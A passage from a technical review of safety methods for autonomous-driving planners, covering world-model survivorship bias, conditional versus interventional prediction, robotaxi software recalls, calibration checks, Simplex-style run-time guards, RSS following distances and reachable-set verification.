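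According to *SCORP* (2026), most fine-tuning of diffusion planners is done offline because training in live simulated traffic is unstable, as errors accumulate and the other vehicles keep changing their behaviour. But a planner can't learn what happens when it relies on other cars if the cars in its simulator don't react. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) shows another limit of rewards calculated from recordings. Fine-tuning raised the planner's open-loop score, but its speed error rose from 0.64 to 0.70 m/s.

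SPLT and UNREST have results from CARLA, ESPER and Dichotomy of Control from games and other simulated tasks, and the planner of Nie and colleagues from nuPlan and a related benchmark. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) does report runs on a real vehicle, an electric chassis less than three metres long and limited to 40 km/h. Those runs used one planner fine-tuned on rewards and another fine-tuned on people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The paper's proposed version was tested only in simulation. Waymo's planner drives on public roads every day, but the company has not published how it weighs bad outcomes.

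### What speaks for each method

IQL is the best starting point for a team whose recordings include failures. It matched or beat SPLT on NoCrash, needs neither a target return nor a traffic model, and leaves plenty of time in the planning cycle. Because it averages over outcomes, it can still choose an action with a small chance of a serious crash, so it needs a realistic crash penalty and a firm limit on gaps.

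SPLT's rule suits manoeuvres such as following another car in a single lane, where only a few responses are possible and the planner should prepare for all of them. At a busy junction, CVaR over the same table of futures is more practical. The team can start with a cautious $\alpha$ and raise it until waiting times meet the limit in the safety requirement, provided the accepted gaps stay long enough.

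UNREST is a good option if the recorded drivers were good and the car's computer is small. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control make most sense when an operator has to set a target and needs the car to achieve it on average, but the driving results so far do not justify their extra complexity. A company that already has a large imitation or diffusion planner will probably prefer to fine-tune it, and should do so with simulated drivers who sometimes refuse to yield.

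Contingency planning works with any of these methods and is the most direct remedy for freezing, so a car that makes unprotected turns should have it.

All of these methods depend on what the recordings contain. If no oncoming driver in the data ever refused to yield, SPLT's worst case will be mild and IQL's average will be too high.

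## Checking the predictions the planner relies on

SPLT and CVaR can guard only against futures that the world model generates. If the model never generates a crash, neither method makes the car drive more cautiously. An engineer therefore has to check the predictions separately from the rule that uses them.

### Survivorship bias in world models

Driving recordings contain many dangerous moments but almost no crashes, because drivers usually brake or swerve in time. A model trained on these recordings therefore tends to predict that dangerous moments will end safely, which is a form of survivorship bias. In November 2026, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measured this bias in Vista and GEM, two published models that generate video of the road ahead given the vehicle's trajectory. The study compared them with a new model designed to correct the bias.

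The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the car that was filming. They started predictions about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. Each model received one camera frame and the path the car actually drove, but nothing about where other road users would go. It then generated 25 frames, which the researchers labelled by hand as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had made them.

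When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes, GEM in 12% and the new model in 86%. Vista and GEM improved when started closer to the crash, but they missed most collisions at all four starting times. The conflict is usually visible half a second ahead, so uncertainty about the distant future can't explain those misses.

These figures are good evidence of bias, but a warning half a second before a crash is of little use to a planner. At 50 km/h, the car is then 7 metres from a stationary obstacle and will hit it at about 35 km/h, even if it instantly brakes as hard as dry asphalt allows. The planner needs at least two seconds' warning, but the correct prediction is less clear that early. Some of the 100 drivers could still have avoided a crash at that point, so a model that predicts a crash for all of them may be too pessimistic.

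The researchers also sorted the collisions missed at half a second by how the generated video avoided them. Most often, the ego vehicle left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by stopping. It was also common for the gap between the vehicles never to close, because they moved at similar speeds or the scene froze. These two patterns account for nearly two-thirds of the misses for both Vista and GEM. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished. In one scene where a van crosses the ego vehicle's path, Vista made the van disappear and GEM stopped the ego vehicle.

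It is a particularly bad error for a planner if the ego vehicle in the predicted video doesn't follow the path the model was given. For example, if the path has the car keep going but the video shows it braking, the planner will rate keeping going as safe based on what happens when the car brakes. An engineer can detect this error without crash data by comparing the ego vehicle's motion in the video with the given path.

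A model could find every crash by always predicting one, so the study also counted false alarms. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, the new model generated a collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips from nuScenes, a dataset of routine city driving, no model exceeded 1%. The 8% is only four clips, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 19%. Even 19% is far below 86%, which suggests that the new model responds to the traffic and not just to the look of dashcam footage.

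The new model was trained on about 6,200 crash clips as well as routine driving, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. The study does not test how this weighting affects crash prediction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the crash clips. The training data also included other videos from the collection used in the test.

Better predictions led to better choices. In 200 benchmark scenes, two planners each proposed a trajectory and only one succeeded. Choosing between them using Vista's predictions gave an average score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 using the new model's. Always choosing the successful trajectory would have scored 0.959. Failed trajectories scored below 0.2, which implies that Vista's predictions led to the right choice in roughly 58–66% of scenes and the new model's in 77–82%.

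In a small field test, researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a van that a person drove at roughly 7–14 km/h. The dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle in three of the six trials, and two trials took place in snow. The researchers then picked ten moments from each trial and used each model's predictions to choose between driving on and braking, counting the driver's own action as correct. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista's predictions led to the correct choice in all 30 cases. The new model's predictions did so in 27 and led to braking too early in the other three. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista's predictions led to braking in only 9 of 30 cases, and the new model's in all 30.

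Those 60 decisions come from only six runs, and the researchers chose the moments by hand. The model did not control the van and could not have, because it takes 23 seconds to generate one clip. It also uses a single front camera, so it can't predict a conflict that develops outside that camera's view. The researchers generated only one video per input, which does not show the probability the model assigns to a crash, and a planner that uses CVaR would need that probability.

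### Mistaking correlation for influence

A model that predicts crashes well can still misjudge how other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is joining a motorway, with another car slightly behind it in the nearest lane. In the recordings, human drivers in this position start to accelerate and watch the other car for a second. The other car eases off in 70% of cases. If it does, 90% of the merging drivers keep accelerating, and if it doesn't, only 10% do. Among the recordings in which the merging driver kept accelerating, the share in which the other car eased off is

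$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 95\%$$

A predictor that takes the ego vehicle's whole future path as input learns that, when the ego vehicle accelerates, there is a 4.5% chance that the other car won't ease off to make room. But if the planner commits to accelerating whatever the other car does, the real chance is 30%.

Tang and colleagues call the first kind of forecast conditional and the second interventional. Let $h_t$ be the other car's state at step $t$ and $r_t$ the ego vehicle's, with the starting situation given. Then the two forecasts are

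$$p(h_{1:T} \mid r_{1:T}) = \prod_t p(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, r_{1:T})$$

$$p(h_{1:T} \mid do(r_{1:T})) = \prod_t p(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, r_{<t})$$

The $do$ means the planner sets the path instead of observing it, so the forecast for each step uses only the part already driven ($r_{<t}$), not the whole path ($r_{1:T}$).

A predictor could instead ignore the ego vehicle's plan. According to *INTERACT* (2026), most existing predictors forecast from past motion alone, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that benchmarks usually test them that way. But such a predictor can't forecast other drivers making room in response to a merge, so the planner may wait at the end of the slip road. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) says that planners whose predictions depend on the ego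 vehicle's plan drive more assertively. This helps if other drivers really do respond, but the inflated 95% would also make a planner more assertive, so assertive driving isn't evidence that the predictor is right.

Tang and colleagues suggest training one model of all the vehicles together, then fixing the ego vehicle's actions while the model predicts the others. *INTERACT* uses SMART, a traffic model that predicts step by step, and makes its forecasts depend on the ego plan without retraining SMART. If each step uses only earlier steps, later parts of the plan can't influence the forecast for earlier moments.

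This does not remove the effect of signals the sensors miss, such as one driver waving another through. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, point out that recordings contain outcomes only for the actions drivers took. A claim about any other action needs explicit assumptions, backed where possible by experiments or interactive simulation. Tang and colleagues also recommend a detector for plans unlike those in the training data, so that the planner can't exploit the model's unsupported forecasts.

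### Predictions inside an end-to-end planner

An end-to-end planner may not output a forecast of other cars, but an engineer can look for one in its internal activations. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one quantity from a network's activations. Their probes were trained to read where another car would be one to four seconds later. The researchers studied an imitation planner, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, and SMART.

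When the imitation planner crashed in simulation, the signal for the area around the other car became strong only in the last second before impact. The reinforcement-learning planner showed a similar pattern, but it crashed much less often, so there were fewer cases to analyse. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in one second, which is about the distance it needs to brake to a stop on a dry road, so any delay means a collision.

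Jeon and colleagues compared this signal with its average over whole runs, but not with the signal in conflicts the planners avoided. A planner that detects most dangers early will still tend to crash in the cases it detects late. The result therefore can't show how often the planners detect danger too late overall.

Another test removed all other cars from the scene, which should make driving easier. Instead, the planners left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. This suggests that they relied on other cars for something besides avoiding collisions. More training data reduced the effect.

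Jeon and colleagues also altered the internal prediction for one car and checked whether the ego vehicle's planned path changed. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation planner, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning planner and 40 of 64 for SMART. Most of these cases introduced a new conflict, and between 5 and 16 per model corrected a wrong prediction. The predictions clearly affect the plan, but the plan did not change in about four cases in ten. In a few of these, the original plan may have been suitable. An audit should therefore check both whether the predictions are accurate and whether the planner uses them. The researchers read the new plans through another probe and did not carry them out, so this experiment doesn't show that the cars would have avoided a crash.

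### Comparison with a constant-velocity forecast

A simple forecast assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current speed and heading. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) compared this with a language world model, a small language model trained to predict how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds. Every half second, a separate decision model called Jev chose among up to five actions, such as speeding up or changing lane. It received a short description of the predicted consequences of each action.

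In simulated merging, Jev collided in 26.0% of 500 runs when it had only a description of the scene. The rate fell to 2.4% with the language world model and to 2.8% with the constant-velocity forecast, which had two more collisions. In traffic replayed from recordings of two Californian freeways, the rate fell from 48.2% to 2.8% with the language world model and to 1.8% with constant velocity. The confidence intervals for the two forecasts overlap widely in both settings, so the study does not show which is safer.

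Qu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the forecasts directly. They counted an action as dangerous if it led to a collision or came within 1.5 seconds of one.

| Setting | Forecast | Dangerous actions detected | Collisions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Constant velocity | 89.1% | 95.1% | 6.1% |
| Simulator | Language world model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 2.9% |
| Replayed traffic | Constant velocity | 92.3% | 95.1% | 17.0% |
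| Replayed traffic | Language world model | 92.7% | 91.3% | 10.0% |

The learned model's clearest advantage is fewer false alarms. The constant-velocity forecast assumes that a following driver won't brake, so it often predicts a rear-end collision when the ego vehicle slows down. In replayed traffic, the car took 3.4 seconds to stop on request with this forecast and 1.8 seconds with the learned one. The constant-velocity forecast also works badly on curves. On a roundabout, it missed 29% of dangerous actions, while the learned model missed 7.5%.

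The simple forecast probably does so well partly because it never predicts that another driver will yield. It learns nothing from recordings, so it has no survivorship bias and can't treat correlation as influence. But it can't predict that a lead car is about to brake. A learned predictor should beat this baseline at the same false-alarm rate before a team relies on it. Constant velocity would detect only 85% of dangerous actions at the language world model's false-alarm rate in replayed traffic.

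The study gave both forecasts exact positions from the simulator and did not test them on a vehicle. The language world model also gives no estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Three recalls over misjudged motion

Robotaxi companies have recalled software because it wrongly predicted another vehicle's motion. The crashes behind these recalls show what kinds of motion predictors have got wrong in commercial service. They are not evidence about planners that aim for a target return, because the recall filings don't describe how the planners chose their actions.

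On 3 June 2022, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was making an unprotected left turn in San Francisco. An oncoming car approached at about 64 km/h, above the 40 km/h limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right into the robotaxi's path, so the robotaxi braked hard. The other car went straight and hit the robotaxi's right rear side. Shepardson (2022) reported two injuries.

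Cruise temporarily disabled unprotected left turns and recalled the software on 80 vehicles. It said the crash was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), NHTSA suggested the recall filing. The software had predicted a danger that did not occur, so its prediction was not too optimistic. It had also predicted that the other driver would obey the lane markings, and stopping in the junction was safe only if the driver did. Cruise maintained that stopping carried the least potential for a serious collision, given the information available to the software at the time.

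In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. Nobody was hurt, according to CBS News.

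The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from January, about ten weeks before the crash. A team should therefore repeat its prediction tests for every release, including tests on kinds of vehicle that earlier versions handled correctly.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024). The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turning lane, according to Shepardson's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024). A second Waymo car hit the same pickup minutes later. Waymo (2024) attributes the wrong prediction of the pickup's motion to the persistent mismatch between the directions the tow truck and the pickup were facing. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was injured. NHTSA (2024) lists 444 affected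 systems, all updated by 12 January 2024.

As the second collision shows, two cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation, so a team estimating risk can't treat their errors as independent.

### Checks to run

**Calibration.** A forecast is calibrated if events with a predicted probability of $p$ happen a share $p$ of the time:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

To check a forecast such as "the oncoming driver will not slow down", the engineer groups cases by predicted probability $\hat p$ and compares $\hat p$ in each group with how often the event happened ($Y = 1$).

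A model's predicted probabilities can match observed frequencies overall but be dangerously wrong in some situations. Suppose that oncoming drivers fail to slow down in 30% of encounters with short gaps and 2.2% of other encounters, and that short gaps make up a tenth of all encounters. A model that always predicts 5% is calibrated overall, but it understates the risk at short gaps by a factor of six. Engineers should therefore check calibration separately for short gaps and for the actions the planner chooses. A planner that compares many candidate actions tends to pick those whose risk the model underestimates, even if the model is calibrated across all candidates.

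Ma and colleagues warn that a model trained on extra examples of rare events needs recalibration. In the survivorship study, crash clips made up 41% of the new model's training samples after the researchers repeated clips of turns. If crash and safe clips otherwise resemble those on the road, the corrected odds of a crash are

$$\text{odds}_{\text{road}} = \text{odds}_{\text{model}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{road}}/(1-\pi_{\text{road}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

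where $\pi$ is the share of crashes in each setting. If one stretch of road driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, a prediction of 90% from a model trained on this mixture corresponds to about one in 7,700. Recalibration can't add a future that the model is unable to represent. If a predictor assumes that every vehicle moves in the direction it faces, no adjustment to its probabilities will produce the path of a pickup towed backwards.

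The test set for measuring recall of rare outcomes should contain real crashes, near misses and variations on known failures, such as a car that goes straight on from a turning lane. The engineer starts predictions at several times before each conflict and generates many futures from each start. Fifty futures can include a crash that the model gives a low probability, which a single future would usually miss.

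Some missed futures matter much more than others. The 2025 survey of motion prediction notes that an error about a car turning away may have no effect on the plan, while a similar error about one crossing the ego vehicle's path could be catastrophic. Ma and colleagues propose measuring critical-branch recall, which focuses on futures that could change the planner's decision. To find them, the engineer removes one future, reassigns its probability by a stated rule and checks whether the planner chooses a different action.

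**False alarms.** The engineer measures false alarms per hour on ordinary driving, using the same model and threshold as in the recall test. A model that makes one four-second prediction every four seconds, and falsely predicts a collision in 1% of them, produces nine false alarms an hour. At that 1% rate, if real crashes occur in one four-second stretch in 100,000, even a model that detects all of them will produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real crash. A planner that brakes hard for every predicted crash would endanger the cars behind it, so it needs calibrated probabilities.

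To test counterfactual actions, the engineer gives the predictor the same scene with several ego plans, such as braking, holding speed and accelerating. In each prediction, the ego vehicle must follow the given plan. If two plans are identical for the first two seconds, the forecasts for other vehicles over those two seconds should match, apart from random variation. The engineer can also change the scene to test how the planner responds. For example, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks a model for its path during a left turn, then asks again with a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk.

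These checks can expose an inconsistent model, but they can't show how real drivers would respond to an action that nobody took. To find out, a team can run an experiment on the road in which the car chooses at random between two safe actions, such as edging forward now or half a second later. The choice doesn't depend on what the other driver did, so a difference in how often drivers yield reflects the car's influence. The team can then compare that difference with the model's prediction.

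## Adding run-time checks and a fallback

A planner can pass all of these tests and still accept too short a gap in a situation that no tester thought of. Engineers therefore add simpler software that checks every plan while the car drives and can overrule the planner. The safety argument then depends less on the planner and more on the rules in this software, which people can read and analyse.

### The planner, the check and the backup

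Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. They first developed it to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a safe controller that performs less well, and a monitor that switches control between them.

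In a car, the learned planner is the high-performance controller. In each cycle it proposes a trajectory, and the run-time check tests it against the road edge, the available grip, the traffic rules and the places that other road users could reach. The car follows the trajectory if it passes, and otherwise follows a backup trajectory that the check approved in an earlier cycle. The backup has to exist already, because a search that starts after the planner has failed may take too long or find nothing.

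A check can also correct a plan instead of replacing it. The guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) picks the permitted command closest to the one the driving network proposed, so it leaves a safe command unchanged. This works well for small errors, such as following slightly too closely. But a car that starts turning into a short gap and then brakes may stop in the oncoming lane, so the check has to reject the whole turn before the car crosses the centre line.

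The EU limit described earlier, 3.8 seconds for an oncoming car at 50 km/h, would serve as such a check. It requires the oncoming car's distance and speed but no prediction of its driver's intentions, so overly optimistic predictions by the planner about that driver can't affect it.

### What independence requires

A run-time check adds little safety if it fails whenever the planner does. The most obvious weakness they can share is perception, as in the earlier case where a motorcycle was missing from the list of objects that both used.

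The safety methodology of Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, uses one perception system with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that the probability of both missing a critical object is the product of their individual miss probabilities, which is true only if the misses are independent. In that case, if each system misses one object in 10,000, both miss the same object once in 100 million. But if heavy spray or an unusual load affects both systems, so that the second misses 1% of the objects the first has missed, the joint rate is one in a million, or 100 times higher. A team has to measure this conditional rate, because separate tests of the two systems don't measure it.

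As well as perception, a planner and its run-time check may share a computer, and both stop if it fails. A wrong map or a badly calibrated sensor can also mislead both. If the check is a learned model trained on the planner's recordings, it may assign an equally high probability to oncoming drivers yielding. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends that monitors observe the system through channels separate from the main pipeline, and that the main pipeline be unable to bypass an intervention.

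*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tested the perception part of this in CARLA. The learned layer failed to detect an obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane, and a separate safety layer braked for it. The researchers ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car, so these runs show that it avoided the obstacle but not that it could continue its journey. In a second experiment, on nuPlan, the safety layer passed its detections to the planner, which could then replan earlier and completed the route in a significant fraction of runs. Sharing detections makes driving smoother, but the safety layer must still be able to brake when the planner doesn't act on them.

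### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of rules for such a check. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed it, based on work at Mobileye. RSS turns five rules of ordinary careful driving into formulas, including rules against hitting anyone from behind and cutting in recklessly.

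For two cars driving in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}\right\}$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response and then brakes at only $b_{\text{own}}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\text{lead}}$ from the start. The first three terms sum to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's.

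Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the ego vehicle may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during it and then brakes at no less than 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s²:

$$10 + 0.4 + \frac{21.5^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ m}$$

A proof by induction shows that this distance is enough. While the gap is larger than $d_{\min}$, the ego vehicle may drive without restriction. Once the gap becomes too small, the ego vehicle has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was just long enough for this when the danger began, so the cars don't touch. The check can calculate the limit for each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest one, which keeps the check fast. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies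 the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and for oncoming cars.

However, the result depends heavily on how hard the lead car is assumed to brake:

| Assumed maximum braking of the lead car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| It stops instantly | 68 m |

The rule can therefore also allow too short a gap. If the ego vehicle keeps 35 metres and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6, the ego vehicle can follow the rule and still hit the stationary lead car at about 29 km/h. This is the worst case, where the ego vehicle accelerates during its response and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If it brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops in time, but a driver close behind may not.

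Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. They explain that a car that treats every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly would obstruct normal traffic, so they want regulators to set the assumed values.

The guarantee that RSS aims to provide also covers only crashes that the ego vehicle causes. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid a driver who swerves into it. Mobileye's goal of zero failures for its driving policy likewise applies only to crashes that its car causes, whereas passengers care about all crashes.

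### Choosing the assumptions

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, covers the assumptions that rules like RSS need. Developers applying it should consider what is reasonably foreseeable, which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of a set of common scenarios. When following another vehicle, the quantity is how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. At a junction with a blocked view, the quantities include the acceleration, braking and change of direction of road users who may be hidden. IEEE's examples of how to apply the standard include a trajectory monitor that checks that the planner's output respects the assumptions.

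The standard leaves the choice of values to the developer. A companion document from 2024, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on finding them, and an amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user (IEEE). The standard does not cover perception and prediction errors, and IEEE's working group notes that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Taking the values from recordings can reintroduce the optimism the check was meant to remove. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone video of a road on a German university campus. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by a lead vehicle was 2.01 m/s². A car can brake about four times as hard on dry asphalt, but evidently no lead vehicle needed to during the recording. Even if a developer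 added a margin by doubling the recorded maximum and rounding up to 4.5 m/s², the RSS gap at 20 m/s would be only 24 metres.

By contrast, a German regulation cited by IEEE lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which is close to the physical limit of tyres. Physical limits are the better source for this value, since using them adds only a few metres to the following distance. They are less practical for pedestrians. IEEE's literature review includes a running speed of 12.4 m/s, and a car programmed to assume that every person on the pavement will run into the road at that speed would hardly move in a city.

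### Keeping a safe stop available

Reachable-set verification is more general than RSS, which uses a separate formula for each kind of encounter. The verifier calculates every position that another road user could reach while following traffic rules and staying within given limits on speed and acceleration. A trajectory is safe if the ego vehicle's possible positions never overlap with those of other road users.

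The verifier requires this only for a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a stop, because requiring it for a whole journey would be far too restrictive. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the procedure. The car starts in a safe state with a verified fail-safe trajectory. It may carry out the next piece of its intended plan only if another verified fail-safe trajectory will be available at the end of that piece. If the verifier can't find one, the planner adapts its plan, and if that fails too, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

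If the fail-safe trajectory brakes gently, the verifier rejects more plans because it must allow for a wider range of positions for other cars. Braking from 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and half as long at 8 m/s². Another car at the same speed, which may continue or brake hard, could be anywhere within a 12-metre stretch at the end of the shorter stop and a 36-metre stretch at the end of the longer one. Harder braking, however, is riskier for the traffic behind. The 2018 paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

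The calculation can be slow. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) verified one planned trajectory among six other vehicles, allowing for disturbances and measurement errors. The traffic produced 170 forbidden regions, each covering a tenth of a second. The proof took 64 seconds, 640 times as long as a typical planning cycle, so a verifier on a moving car has to use simpler sets.

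*SanDRA* (2025) puts a reachability check around a language model that chooses driving manoeuvres. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to remove options that would break traffic rules, and the full reachable sets to rule out collisions. It computes fail-safe solutions in parallel, so one is always available. However, the sets contain only what other road users could legally do, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver coming the wrong way down the street.

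*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, to supply both an intended trajectory and a fail-safe one. The verifier tests the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case positions of other traffic. Having the same component produce both trajectories matters little, as long as the verifier has its own source for road users' positions.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

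A rule-based check covers only the dangers someone wrote a rule for. A planner can also become unreliable because a scene is unlike its training data, and three kinds of detector are designed to flag this.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The detector measures how far their outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$ lie from their average $\bar f(x)$:

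$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\rVert^2$$

In familiar scenes the networks tend to agree, because the training data determined their answers. But they all learned from the same recordings, so if no oncoming driver in those recordings refused to yield, all five networks will probably predict that the next driver will yield too. If that driver doesn't, $u$ will be low even though the car needs a warning.

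A density score measures how unusual a scene is. A common version takes the planner's internal description of the scene, $\phi(x)$, and calculates its distance from the training average $\mu$, scaled by the normal variation $\Sigma$:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu)}$$

This can catch snow, a flooded road or a carnival float, but it doesn't measure danger. A lorry with odd paint may score high, while an ordinary car whose driver is about to brake scores low.

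Conformal prediction turns any such score into a bound with a stated miss rate. Suppose an engineer wants a bound on the error in another car's predicted position. The engineer records the errors in $n$ calibration cases, sorts them, and takes as the bound $q$ the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For a new case drawn in the same way as the others,

$$P(\text{error} \le q) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

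With 999 cases and $\alpha$ at 5%, the bound is the 950th smallest error. The method is attractive because it requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

Like overall calibration, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. Suppose 1% of encounters involve a driver who doesn't yield. If the bound holds in none of those encounters but in 96% of the others, its overall coverage is still 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%. The bound therefore meets a 95% guarantee despite failing in every encounter where it matters.

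Calibrating the dangerous cases separately would fix this, but it takes many of them. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 recorded encounters with drivers who did not yield. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, but a planner that accepts shorter gaps than the recorded drivers did will create encounters that differ from them.

These detectors can help make the car more careful, but none is good enough to be the only safeguard. Because many alarms will be false, the car should usually respond to one by slowing down and using stricter RSS values rather than making an emergency stop.

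### What companies use, and how to test a guard

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues that relying on a single end-to-end model is risky because even the best models still hallucinate (Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026)). Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate AI-based system that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a hard backstop.

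A check that uses AI may handle more situations than a short list of formulas, but it loses the main advantage of the Simplex architecture, which is that people can verify the check more easily than the planner. It therefore needs its own test evidence. In the foundation model that Waymo described in 2025, the same decoder generates the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. If the validation layer depends on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the trajectories and their validation. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't say which inputs only that layer uses.

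Mobileye uses RSS for its driving policy and combines its subsystems in a Primary-Guardian-Fallback arrangement. The guardian checks whether the primary system's output is valid, and the car uses the fallback's output if it isn't, so the whole system fails only if at least two of the three do. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Mobileye doesn't have the car brake whenever the camera, radar or lidar signals a need to, because the company says this would triple the probability of unnecessary braking.

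Of the three, NVIDIA's separate safety-certified stack, described earlier, has the clearest separation on paper. But none of these accounts includes data on how often the planner and its check fail together, which is required for the safety case.

The experiment in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* is a good model for testing a guard. It runs the same driving network with and without the guard, keeping the weights fixed, so any difference comes from the guard. The scenarios repeat a known hazard on the same road and change only the look and arrangement of the objects. The main measure is the harmonic mean of a driving score and the share of routes completed cleanly. It stays low if either is low, so a guard can't score well by making the car crawl to prevent collisions.

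### Late and unnecessary braking

Even a check with the right rule can act too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. The response time $\rho$ in the RSS formula must therefore include the whole delay from light reaching the sensor to the brakes starting to slow the car. Engineers should measure it on the car, with the computer under full load, and use a value near the slowest result rather than the average.

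A run-time check that brakes too readily endangers people in the vehicles behind. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) studied a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill when it loses its connection. From the same campus recordings that Certad and colleagues used, they took about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another and simulated the front vehicle suddenly stopping. In the simulation, the following driver brakes at up to 3.4 m/s² after a reaction time. The ranges below cover two models of that driver.

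| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These are shares of simulated moments, not crash rates. Many of the moments come from the same pair of vehicles a fraction of a second apart, and real drivers can brake harder than 3.4 m/s². With both vehicles braking at 6.5 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, the share was still about 10%. The comparison between the columns is more reliable than the individual figures, and it supports braking gently wherever there is room ahead.

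When an override stops the car for a danger that exists only in its software, nothing on the road warns the driver behind, just as when the car stops because it has lost its connection. A good check therefore intervenes early and mildly, and saves full braking for obstacles that leave no other choice. Engineers should also include the vehicle behind when they estimate the harm from a false alarm.

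### Where the car stops

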